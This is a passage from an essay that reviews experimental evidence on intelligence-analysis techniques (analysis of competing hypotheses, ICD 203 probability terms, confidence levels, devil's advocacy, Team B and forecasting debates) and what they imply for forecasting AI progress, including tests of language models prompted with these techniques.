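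Dhami and colleagues found that the ACH group did not follow all the steps. Most of its members broke the rule of counting only contrary evidence, and four in five of the analysts who were not assigned a technique drew their own matrix anyway, so the two groups worked more alike than their labels suggest. These analysts had just finished the course, and an agency can hardly expect them to follow the steps more faithfully a year later, though a defender of ACH could still say the test was unfair.

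ACH also seems to have distracted the analysts from base rates, which in this case were the sizes of the tribes. Karvetski and Mandel report that analysts who used ACH were less likely to take them into account. This would be a serious drawback for AI forecasters, who seem to have neglected base rates when forecasting progress on the MATH benchmark.

### Later experiments

Researchers have since tested ACH on other people and kinds of evidence, with similar results. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith gave people an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which they read the evidence. In a randomised trial, 191 law students read about a criminal suspect and could then ask for more evidence. Those trained in ACH asked for similar evidence to those who had only read about cognitive bias, and gave similar ratings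 of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

Karvetski, Mandel and David Irwin also asked people playing the role of analysts to judge probabilities before and after using ACH. Their individual accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a control group. But the averages of their judgments were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew as more people's judgments were averaged. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to combine SATs with pooled forecasts.

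The same researchers found that people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made the mistake worse. This is probably the most worrying result for AI forecasters, because an analyst could enter METR's report on Anthropic and the forecasts based on it as separate rows, and nothing in ACH's eight steps would stop them from counting the same evidence several times.

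A common objection to these experiments is that real analysts seldom get exact percentages and perfectly reliable facts. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases with vaguer evidence. In each case, participants estimated how likely it was that a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Their evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and reports from two informants with ratings for reliability and credibility.

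There was no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether people were consistent. They asked each person what percentage they would attach to "likely" and to each informant rating, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what that person should conclude. For example, someone might take "likely" to mean 75 percent and trust one informant 55 percent and the other 95 percent. If the background check and the first informant point to a street artist and the second points to a gang member, that person should put the chance of a gang member at about 84 percent.

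ACH gave no advantage on any of the measures. With or without it, people's answers were much too close to 50 percent, and their probabilities for the two explanations added up to between 113 and 121 percent on average. People using ACH were also slightly less consistent when they met the same case with the roles reversed, though the difference was borderline statistically significant. They also gave some weight to worthless evidence. A report from an informant they had said was right only half the time still had about a third of the effect of a report from a perfectly reliable one.

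Dhami, Belton and others (2024) tested the layout of the ACH matrix. They gave 161 students and staff at a British university a case in which counting only the supporting evidence favored hypothesis A, while taking contrary evidence into account favored B. Most participants chose A if they read the case as plain text or saw the hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, but most chose B if the hypotheses were rows. Putting hypotheses in rows may therefore help, perhaps because readers can follow everything about one hypothesis along a single line.

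The researchers also gave similar cases to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. Two thirds already weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, so few had the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Nine people counted only contrary evidence, as ACH requires. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, only three of those nine changed their answer as they should have, compared with nearly all of the people who weighed both sides. Nine people is a small sample, but the result does not support ACH's fifth step.

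### What the reviews conclude

A 2017 review of 12 core techniques rated ACH as effective and the evidence for it as highly credible. Critics answered that the studies behind this rating were small, often lacked a proper control group, and mostly measured bias instead of accuracy. The review also predates most of the experiments described above.

A critical review in 2024 covered six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may harm it, though parts of the technique might help. It advised agencies not to require analysts to learn or use ACH. Mandel co-wrote the review and worked on several of the experiments, so it is less independent than it may appear. But two studies he did not run, the law students' trial and Whitesmith's experiment, also found no clear benefit. The review's conclusion about ACH seems right, but the other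 techniques need separate evidence.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If analysts' probabilities don't add up correctly, someone else can correct them afterward. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which add up to 120. The smallest overall change that brings the total to 100 is to subtract 5 points from each, which gives 15, 25, 35 and 25. Dividing each number by 1.2 also works.

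In the experiment with 50 British analysts, subtracting the same amount from each of an analyst's probabilities cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and dividing them all by the same number cut it to 13. Neither correction required training. Correcting the probabilities also nearly eliminated the difference in error between the two groups, which suggests that the ACH group's extra error came mainly from giving probabilities that were too high overall. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61 percent below the original figure. Averaging three analysts was enough to get most of this further benefit.

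These gains are less impressive than they look. When the researchers applied the same correction and averaging to random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount, because averaged random numbers end up near 25 percent each, which was a decent answer to this question. A corrected individual forecast was only about as accurate as assigning 25 percent to every tribe. The 50 analysts' average did contain real knowledge, because it beat that simple answer and its ranking of the tribes improved as it included more analysts, which did not happen with the random numbers.

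AI forecasters could easily use the same check. Suppose someone is sure that a milestone will come eventually, and gives a 40 percent chance that it arrives in 2027, 35 percent for 2028, 30 percent for 2029 and 20 percent for any later date. These add up to 125 percent, and dividing each by 1.25 gives 32, 28, 24 and 16 percent. The new probabilities are coherent, but rescaling doesn't show whether the forecaster was too confident about 2027 in particular. It also would not have helped the forecasters whose probabilities were coherent but too low for fast progress.

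### Assumption checks and scenarios

There is much less evidence on the other SATs. The evidence on key assumptions checks comes mostly from people who read finished reports and judged their quality. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that identified four assumptions behind a widely held view. For each assumption, the analysts set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in their information, how confident they were, and what would follow if it was wrong. They also asked whether an assumption that had once been true might have stopped being true. Forecasters would have done well to ask the same question in early 2026 about a steady seven-month doubling time.

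Reports that included a check of their assumptions were particularly clear about which statements were assumptions and which were judgments. In a National Intelligence Council document, the reviewers found a crucial assumption that was open to challenge and nobody had checked. These findings are good reasons to think that the technique makes reports easier to criticise, but they are weak evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate, because nobody scored the forecasts in these reports.

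Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. A likely reason is that people give an event a higher total probability when they consider each way it could happen. Someone might give an AI capability jump a 10 percent chance next year, then give 6 percent each to a jump caused by a new training method, by a sudden increase in computing power and by AI speeding up its own research. If only one of these could happen, the total chance of a jump would be 18 percent. The same effect helps to explain why the British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 percent.

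Imagining scenarios can raise the probabilities people assign to them. This is less clearly harmful when people start out too low, as many AI forecasters have, and scenario training slightly improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournament. But it would also raise forecasts that are already too high. Forecasters who use scenarios should therefore check afterwards that the probabilities of the separate routes fit their probability for the event as a whole.

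Brainstorming has better experimental support as a way to produce ideas, though people produce more when they work separately and then pool their lists than when they talk as a group. Forecasters could use it to find hypotheses for a matrix or routes for a scenario, since comparing possibilities is of little use if the true one is missing.

### Breadth and insight

Many practitioners think that experiments on accuracy test the wrong thing. Stebbins and colleagues say that analysts form judgments, prepare forecasts and generate insights for policymakers. A Brier score mainly measures the forecasts. Artner and colleagues compare an analyst with a football scout, who helps the coach understand and beat the other team but does not have to predict who will win. In response to Tetlock's experiments, Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson likewise said that intelligence agencies use scenarios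 to describe several possible futures, not to predict which one will happen.

The best evidence for this defence is RAND's study of finished intelligence reports. Artner and colleagues read 63 reports, 18 of which showed signs of using at least one SAT. Reports without SATs often contained a lot of expertise, but many predicted a single outcome in which present trends continued, without discussing what could change them. Reports with SATs usually gave a main forecast and then explained what could make it wrong.

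This comparison has two problems. Analysts chose whether to use a technique, so those who did may already have had more time or a greater interest in alternatives. Also, 10 of the 18 reports used scenarios, which cover several outcomes by design, so they would be expected to cover a broader range.

None of the 18 visibly used ACH, although some analysts may have used it without saying so. The critics and the defenders are therefore mostly arguing about different techniques. The critics have good evidence that ACH does not make probability estimates more accurate, and the defenders have some evidence that scenarios and assumption checks produce more informative reports, so both could easily be right.

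The reports that used structured analytic techniques also all dealt with how events might develop. Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant mainly for questions about the present that somebody could already answer, such as whether a company already has a model far better than its public ones, and none of the reports addressed a question of that kind. Someone forecasting AI capabilities might reasonably still compare each piece of evidence with every explanation, but use probabilities instead of adding up inconsistencies.

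Heuer and Pherson also argue that a technique designed to fix a proven weakness in human thinking has "face validity" if it seems to work. This is a reasonable argument for trying a technique, but ACH also had plenty of face validity. The time a technique takes matters too. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts find SATs too slow, especially for urgent reports, though supporters reply that using them early saves editing time later. In a separate survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never used SATs. An agency that wanted only better probabilities could probably improve them more for the same money by asking two more analysts for their own estimates and averaging all three.

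### Language models using the techniques

One practical objection to SATs is that long procedures bore analysts, but this doesn't apply to AI systems. Experiments on SATs are also much cheaper to run with AI systems than with people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 different instructions on four language models from 2024. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench about events such as elections, wars and share prices, and the study compared each instruction's Brier score with that of a plain request for a probability.

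Asking the models for a premortem, in which they imagine that a forecast has turned out wrong and explain why, lowered the average Brier score by 0.008 from a little over 0.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. Asking them to consider alternative scenarios or simulate a debate did no better. Asking them to start from a base rate lowered the score by 0.011, which was not significant by itself either, though the researchers think base rates give a slight benefit.

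The clearest effect was a loss of accuracy when Schoenegger and colleagues told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which raised the score by 0.030. The forecasts also became more extreme, averaging 20 points from 50 percent compared with 13 for the plain request. The worked example above carries the same risk. Bayes' rule is correct, but a forecaster who applies it to poor guesses about the evidence can end up with a confident wrong answer. These models are now far behind the best, so a current one might handle the instruction better.

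Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested newer models with techniques from intelligence analysis. Their 988 cases came from six fields, including machine learning and computer system failures. For each case, they rewrote a finished paper or report to remove its conclusions and asked 15 language models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once with a library of 12 structured analytic techniques to choose from, including analysis of competing hypotheses and structured brainstorming. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into ratings. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons ranked the models in nearly the same order.

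The techniques helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest of the 15, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60. Without the techniques, about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. Across all 15 models, there was almost no relationship between a model's strength and its gain, although Karvetski and Mandel had suggested that the techniques might help weak human analysts and hinder strong ones. Models working through several techniques sometimes ended up with fewer candidate hypotheses, which defeats much of the techniques' purpose.

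Zhong and colleagues measured how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether they were true or helped anyone forecast better. Even so, their results suggest that a team using AI to forecast AI should not simply adopt a standard set of SAT instructions. The team should test its own model with and without the instructions on questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, and repeat the test whenever it changes models.

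## Whether standard confidence language helps

ICD 203 restricts the words a forecaster can use to report a conclusion. In its standard on accuracy, ODNI also says that the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". Officials need forecasts to be both clear and accurate, because they can be misled by misreading an accurate forecast or by correctly understanding a wrong one. Researchers have tested whether standard language improves understanding and accuracy, mostly with statements about world politics and climate rather than AI.

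### From "serious possibility" to ICD 203

In March 1951, American analysts wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

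A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30 percent chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who drafted the report thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

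Kent's remedy was a table that matched five terms to ranges of odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to stop writing phrases such as "serious possibility". The table had no term for anything between 12 and 20 percent. Kent also noticed that an analyst who calls an important event "improbable" when it has a 30 percent chance will probably sound more dismissive than they intend. A table can't solve that problem, which also affects anyone warning of an AI capability jump.

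Some of Kent's colleagues thought that fixed terms gave language a false precision. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using numbers to express probability in 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial mainly to complaints from Pentagon officials about phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the sources.

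DIA then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said these increased their confidence in the agency's judgments, but they were unenthusiastic about the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began giving percentages for all major judgments in one series of reports. The practice continued until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years.

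The survey is weak evidence that the numbers helped. Only 17 percent of the readers replied, and DIA asked whether the numbers were useful but didn't test whether people understood them or whether the forecasts were accurate. Marchio thinks the trial ended largely because its most senior supporters left office. Some analysts had also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look precise. Don Mathis, who wrote reports for DIA at the time, said the percentages did not always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and nobody consistently tracked their accuracy.

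Over the next three decades, some estimates included odds or percentages, but most used words. In 2011 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, recommended that analysts give numerical probabilities whenever possible. ODNI's draft revision of ICD 203 would have let analysts choose between numbers and standard terms, but the version it signed in 2015 requires the terms and does not mention adding percentages.

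### How readers interpret the words

A fixed vocabulary helps only if readers know what the terms mean or look them up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from American intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". They randomly assigned people to one of four formats: the term alone, the term with a link to the ICD 203 table, the term with a pop-up showing its range, or the term followed by its range in brackets. Participants then gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities they thought the reports' writers meant.

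When people saw only the term, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent on average. Putting the range in brackets raised the overlap to 66 percent, while the link and the pop-up made little difference. Readers may not bother to look, since participants in an earlier experiment with statements from climate reports opened the linked table only one time in eight.

The overlap measure was rather harsh. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent is within the official range of 55 to 80, but scores only 60 percent because their range covers 15 of its 25 points. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the answers by how much of each reader's range fell inside the official one, so this reader would score 100 percent. Average agreement rose to 51 percent for the term alone, about 60 for the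 link and the pop-up, and 82 for the brackets, which were still clearly the best format. Agreement was lowest for "unlikely", at 56 percent across the four formats, which is unfortunate for forecasters who want to warn about unlikely events.

The bracket result is limited because participants could get a perfect score by copying the range in front of them. It shows that people use a number they can see, but not that they would make better decisions with it. Most participants were Australian volunteers, and officials who read intelligence every day might know the terms better. But training may not be enough. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters who had learned to associate certain phrases with certain numbers, but whose interpretations still varied as much as other people's when the context changed.

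The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews studies of climate reports and states that readers tend to interpret terms for low probabilities as higher than intended, and terms for high probabilities as lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kent's worry about "improbable", because a reader might overestimate the probability and still take the word as a reason to do nothing.

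Organisations also define the same words differently. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent in ICD 203, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 60 to 90 percent for NATO and 66 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Anyone writing an AI forecast for readers in several countries would need to specify which definition of "likely" they were using, and might as well give the probability as a number.

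Another approach is to fit the definitions to what people already think the words mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this partly by measuring how well people thought each number matched each term. They set the boundary between two terms at the number that matched both equally well. People understood the resulting vocabularies better than the official ones.

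### A vote share reported as a probability

Readers can also misinterpret a number if they don't know what it measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, and the institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

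The experts were asked to forecast a share of votes, which is not a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Another gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens. Both could reasonably answer 23 percent, even though the first expert rules out rapid progress. Similarly, forecasting that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55 percent chance of victory.

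After a reader pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Standard terms would not have prevented the mistake. If the institute had translated 23 percent into ICD 203's vocabulary, it would have called rapid progress "unlikely", and readers would have found it harder to trace the claim back to the survey question. ODNI's request that analysts be clear about the nature of the outcome is more relevant than its list of terms.

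### What rounding costs

Even if every reader understood the terms, an analyst who replaces a number with a term gives up some information. To find out how much this matters, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. Under ICD 203, for example, 62 percent became 67.5 percent, the middle of "likely". They then calculated how much worse the Brier score became on each question:

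| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, average (median) | Superforecasters, average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| Three equal bands | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two equal bands | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |

The three bands represent analysts who use low, moderate and high confidence as if they were probabilities. The two bands represent analysts who write only "we judge" or "we assess", phrases that imply little more than that a statement is probably true.

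Rounding forecasts to ICD 203's bands reduced most forecasters' accuracy only slightly. The losses were consistent enough to be statistically significant, but they would raise the whole group's average Brier score only from 0.153 to about 0.154. Superforecasters lost more accuracy because they could make finer distinctions. On average, rounding their forecasts detectably reduced accuracy unless the scale had at least 11 bands.

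The largest percentages in the table exaggerate the practical loss. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 3 percent raises the score to 0.0009, which is an 800 percent increase but a difference of only 0.0008. A few questions like this can greatly raise the average percentage increase, so the medians are a better guide to the usual loss.

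Friedman and colleagues also examined which forecasts lost the most accuracy when rounded to seven equal bands. For forecasts within about 14 points of 0 or 100 percent, rounding made the superforecasters' median score 32 percent worse. Among all forecasters, it improved the median score for these extreme forecasts by 0.5 percent, or by 7.5 percent under a logarithmic score. Many people had evidently been overconfident, and rounding to the wide bands moved their forecasts away from the extremes.

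An organisation that worries its forecasters are overconfident and underestimate AI should correct their numbers openly instead of using coarse language. The same rounding would raise even a well-founded 1 percent forecast to 7 percent, and would hide from readers that anyone had adjusted it. The result also combines forecasts near 0 with those near 100, so it doesn't show that people underrated unlikely events in particular.

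Bands can also hide a warning. A forecaster could more than triple the estimated chance of a capability jump, from 6 to 19 percent, and the ICD 203 term would still be "very unlikely". A much smaller change, from 19 to 21 percent, would change the term to "unlikely". Under ICD 203, analysts are supposed to explain changes in their judgments, but a reader who compares only the terms would notice only the smaller change.

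In the tournament, neither education nor scores on a numeracy test predicted how finely people could usefully divide their probabilities, once the researchers had accounted for overall accuracy. Working in a team and an hour of training in probability both did. This is some evidence against an objection Kent's poets might raise, that some analysts aren't comfortable with numbers. But the forecasters were volunteers, and the events they forecast were 76 days away on average, so the results may not carry over to reluctant analysts or to forecasts about AI in 2030.

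### Olympiad gold in ICD 203 terms

The 2022 forecasts that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 show what the bands do to an actual capability jump. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance and the domain experts 8.6 percent:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 term | almost no chance | very unlikely |
| Midpoint of the band | 3% | 12.5% |
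| Brier score of the original forecast | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier score at the midpoint | 0.941 | 0.766 |
| Original forecast, if AI had not won gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Midpoint, if AI had not won gold | 0.0009 | 0.016 |

Rounding improved both scores, but only because AI won gold. If it had not, rounding would have made both scores worse, though by much less. On average, rounding helps when the true chance is closer to the midpoint than to the original forecast. It would therefore help the superforecasters' forecast if the true chance was above about 2.7 percent, and the experts' if it was above about 10.6 percent. We can't determine the true chance from a single outcome, so this result can't show whether ICD 203's scale is a good one.

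ICD 203's terms at least preserve the difference between the two groups' forecasts. Under Kent's table, both would have been "almost certainly not", which covers about 2 to 12 percent.

The example also shows why a forecast's clarity and accuracy need separate tests. An official who read the experts' "very unlikely" as 20 percent would have misunderstood them, but would have been better prepared for the gold result than one who knew they meant 8.6 percent. That would have been luck, and a reader who routinely doubled good forecasters' probabilities would usually be worse off. Brackets would have shown the official more clearly what the experts thought, but would not have made the experts' forecast more accurate.

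### Confidence levels in practice

Analysts often seem to use confidence levels in place of probabilities. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included a scale of likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that none of them appear in the key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely, or thought it just as likely but had more doubts about the evidence.

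A National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 explains some of the confusion. In the 1950s, analysts applied confidence to estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures, much as statisticians use margins of error. Agencies later attached confidence levels to one-off judgments without any such calculation. The mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq included confidence levels with no explanation of what they meant.

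The National Intelligence Council later defined its confidence levels in its published estimates. High confidence meant that the information was good "and/or" that the nature of the issue allowed a solid judgment. An analyst could therefore claim high confidence because of good sources, an easy question or both.

ICD 203 left the confidence levels undefined, so agencies chose their own criteria, and they were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Most accepted the three levels and gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. With the same evidence, one agency could therefore report "high confidence" and another "moderate". According to the university's paper, most products appear to default to "moderate". If so, readers learn very little from the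 label.

It also isn't obvious what a confidence level adds, because the quality of the evidence should already have affected the probability.

Confidence could usefully describe how far an estimate might move on new evidence. For example, an analyst might have one coin known to be fair and one bent coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally plausible. The analyst would estimate a 50 percent chance of heads on the first toss of either coin. After eight heads in ten tosses, the estimate for the fair coin would still be 50 percent, but the estimate for the bent coin would rise to (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75 percent. The analyst could therefore reasonably have high confidence in the initial estimate for the fair coin and low confidence in the one for the bent coin.

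The same idea applies to a company's unreleased models. Suppose two analysts each say there is a 20 percent chance that a company already has a model far better than its public ones. The first thinks that seeing the company's internal test results would be equally likely to move the estimate to 17 or 23 percent. The second thinks the results would have a one in four chance of raising it to 65 percent and a three in four chance of lowering it to 5. Both sets of possible estimates average 20 percent, as they should. An official who trusts the second analyst has a much better reason to press for access to the results before deciding what to do.

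An estimate can be stable merely because nobody expects to learn anything, so a clear definition of confidence would have to name the evidence that could change it. An analyst who has no idea whether a new training method will work, and no way of finding out this year, might say 50 percent now and still say it in December. Calling that estimate "high confidence" without explanation would be absurd. It would be clearer to write: "We give this a 20 percent chance. The company's internal test results would probably move our estimate to about 5 or 65 percent."

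The definition would also need common thresholds for low, moderate and high confidence. For rare events, these should probably be ratios rather than percentage points, since a change from 2 percent to 8 percent is only six points but makes the event four times as likely. ODNI already asks analysts to name indicators that would change their uncertainty, so the main addition would be to state how much each indicator would change the estimate. Reviewers could then check whether high-confidence estimates changed less than low-confidence ones when the named evidence arrived.

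## Whether red-teaming an estimate improves it

Analysts usually judge the soundness of their own estimates. Red-teaming gives that job to people who are trying to find fault with them. At least four practices are called red-teaming. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. A rival team writes its own estimate from the same data. An outside reviewer examines a forecaster's model in detail to find mistakes. In a structured debate, people who really disagree exchange arguments and try to work out what would change their minds.

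Intelligence agencies have used devil's advocates for decades and have some experience with rival teams, while AI forecasters have mostly tried outside review and debate. Hardly anyone has measured whether these methods make probability estimates more accurate.

### Devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after the 1973 Yom Kippur War took the country by surprise. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* explains that a devil's advocate offers a different reading of the same inputs everyone else has. The aim is to make analysts and decision makers doubt the prevailing view, according to an abstract by the Israeli researcher Pascovich in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*. The advocate may have to construct the opposing case artificially.

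The Dutch military intelligence service created a similar office in 2008. Claver explains in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* that it reports directly to the service's director. This presumably makes it harder for a department head to suppress criticism. At first the office reviewed intelligence reports, but it now also examines the service's methods and organisation, so the service evidently found it useful.

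Neither office seems to have published a comparison of forecasts before and after its criticism. Israel's office did not prevent another surprise on October 7, 2023, though one failure is weak evidence about its usual effect. Extra doubt would have helped the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey, but the Canadian analysts were already too cautious, and a persuasive devil's advocate could easily have made their forecasts worse.

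In experiments published in 2001, psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that genuine dissent led to more and better ideas than devil's advocacy. Hearing a devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that genuine disagreement was also better than devil's advocacy at stopping groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice.

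These experiments measured people's ideas and information-seeking, so they don't show that a real dissenter makes a probability estimate more accurate. They do suggest that a forecasting team worried about missing an AI capability jump should look for someone who expects one, instead of assigning a sceptical colleague to pretend to expect one.

### Team B

The best-known rival team in intelligence came from a dispute over Soviet nuclear forces. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, found weaknesses in the official estimates and proposed that outsiders write competing ones. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused because he could not see how a temporary group would do a more thorough job than the agencies. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

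The outsiders, known as Team B, used the same highly classified data as the agencies' own analysts, Team A. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* describes three panels, which studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against American bombers, and the Soviet Union's strategic objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, caused most of the controversy. Its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), Bush had picked outsiders "not known for underestimating the Soviet threat".

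Team B had found a real weakness. The CIA's own history of the period says that analysts constantly made judgements about Soviet intentions, but more often left them as assumptions than stated them, and that nearly all the effort went into estimating capabilities. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of Team B's report with a favourable introduction, also faults the agencies for looking at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. It argues that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes.

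The encyclopedia article *Team B* lists several of Team B's own judgments that fared badly, however. The panel said the Soviet Union had "a large and expanding Gross National Product", although the economy was stagnating. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the 235 the Soviets had. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested the Soviets might therefore have deployed one in secret. Analysts made much the same mistake about Iraq in 2002, when they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, concluded after the records became public that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had been wrong.

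The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* was more favorable. It found that outside review was legitimate in principle and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions, and some useful recommendations. But the committee concluded that these were less valuable than they might have been, partly because the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee deliberately did not judge which team was right about the Soviet Union, so its findings do not really contradict Garthoff's.

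Paul Warnke, an arms control official, thought outsiders might usefully evaluate weapons but that an "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives was obviously impractical. This seems too strong, since somebody has to judge intentions, but there is less evidence to limit what a critic can claim about them. With AI, too, a rival team's errors may be harder to show quickly when it speculates about what a company is hiding than when it reanalyses test results.

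### Four months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 persuasion tournament to make people with different views argue. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes its four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
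2. They joined teams of people like themselves, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to work together.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Team members voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

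Little of this changed anyone's mind. At the start, AI experts gave a 6 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end, the experts were at 3 percent and the superforecasters at 0.38 percent. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. All the convergence came from the experts, since the superforecasters had slightly lowered their estimate too. Karger warns that news during the tournament may explain some of the convergence.

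The quality of the arguments varied widely. In one exchange Karger recalls, an expert based a forecast on a philosopher's book, a superforecaster replied that this was only one person's opinion, and neither made any progress. People did change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. The superforecasters' late discovery of Minerva was probably one such case. Debate may therefore be a reasonable way to correct an outdated baseline, but a poor way to settle a disagreement about how the world works.

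Red-teaming also can't correct a mistake that both sides share. AI first won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but superforecasters had predicted 2035 and experts had predicted 2030.

Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If that explanation is right, debates about AI capabilities should go better than debates about extinction, provided the questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to risk embarrassment.

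A separate survey showed how unstable such small probabilities can be. Several hundred members of the public gave a median 2 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers showed them the probabilities of eight or ten rare events for comparison, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people were apparently choosing the lowest number on the list, because when the researchers removed the lowest numbers, several chose the lowest one left. The public's estimate changed by a factor of 600,000 after they saw a short list, compared with a factor of two for the experts after four months of argument. Although the groups were different, anyone who tests a red team on very unlikely events should keep the wording of the questions fixed.

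### Adversarial collaboration and its cruxes

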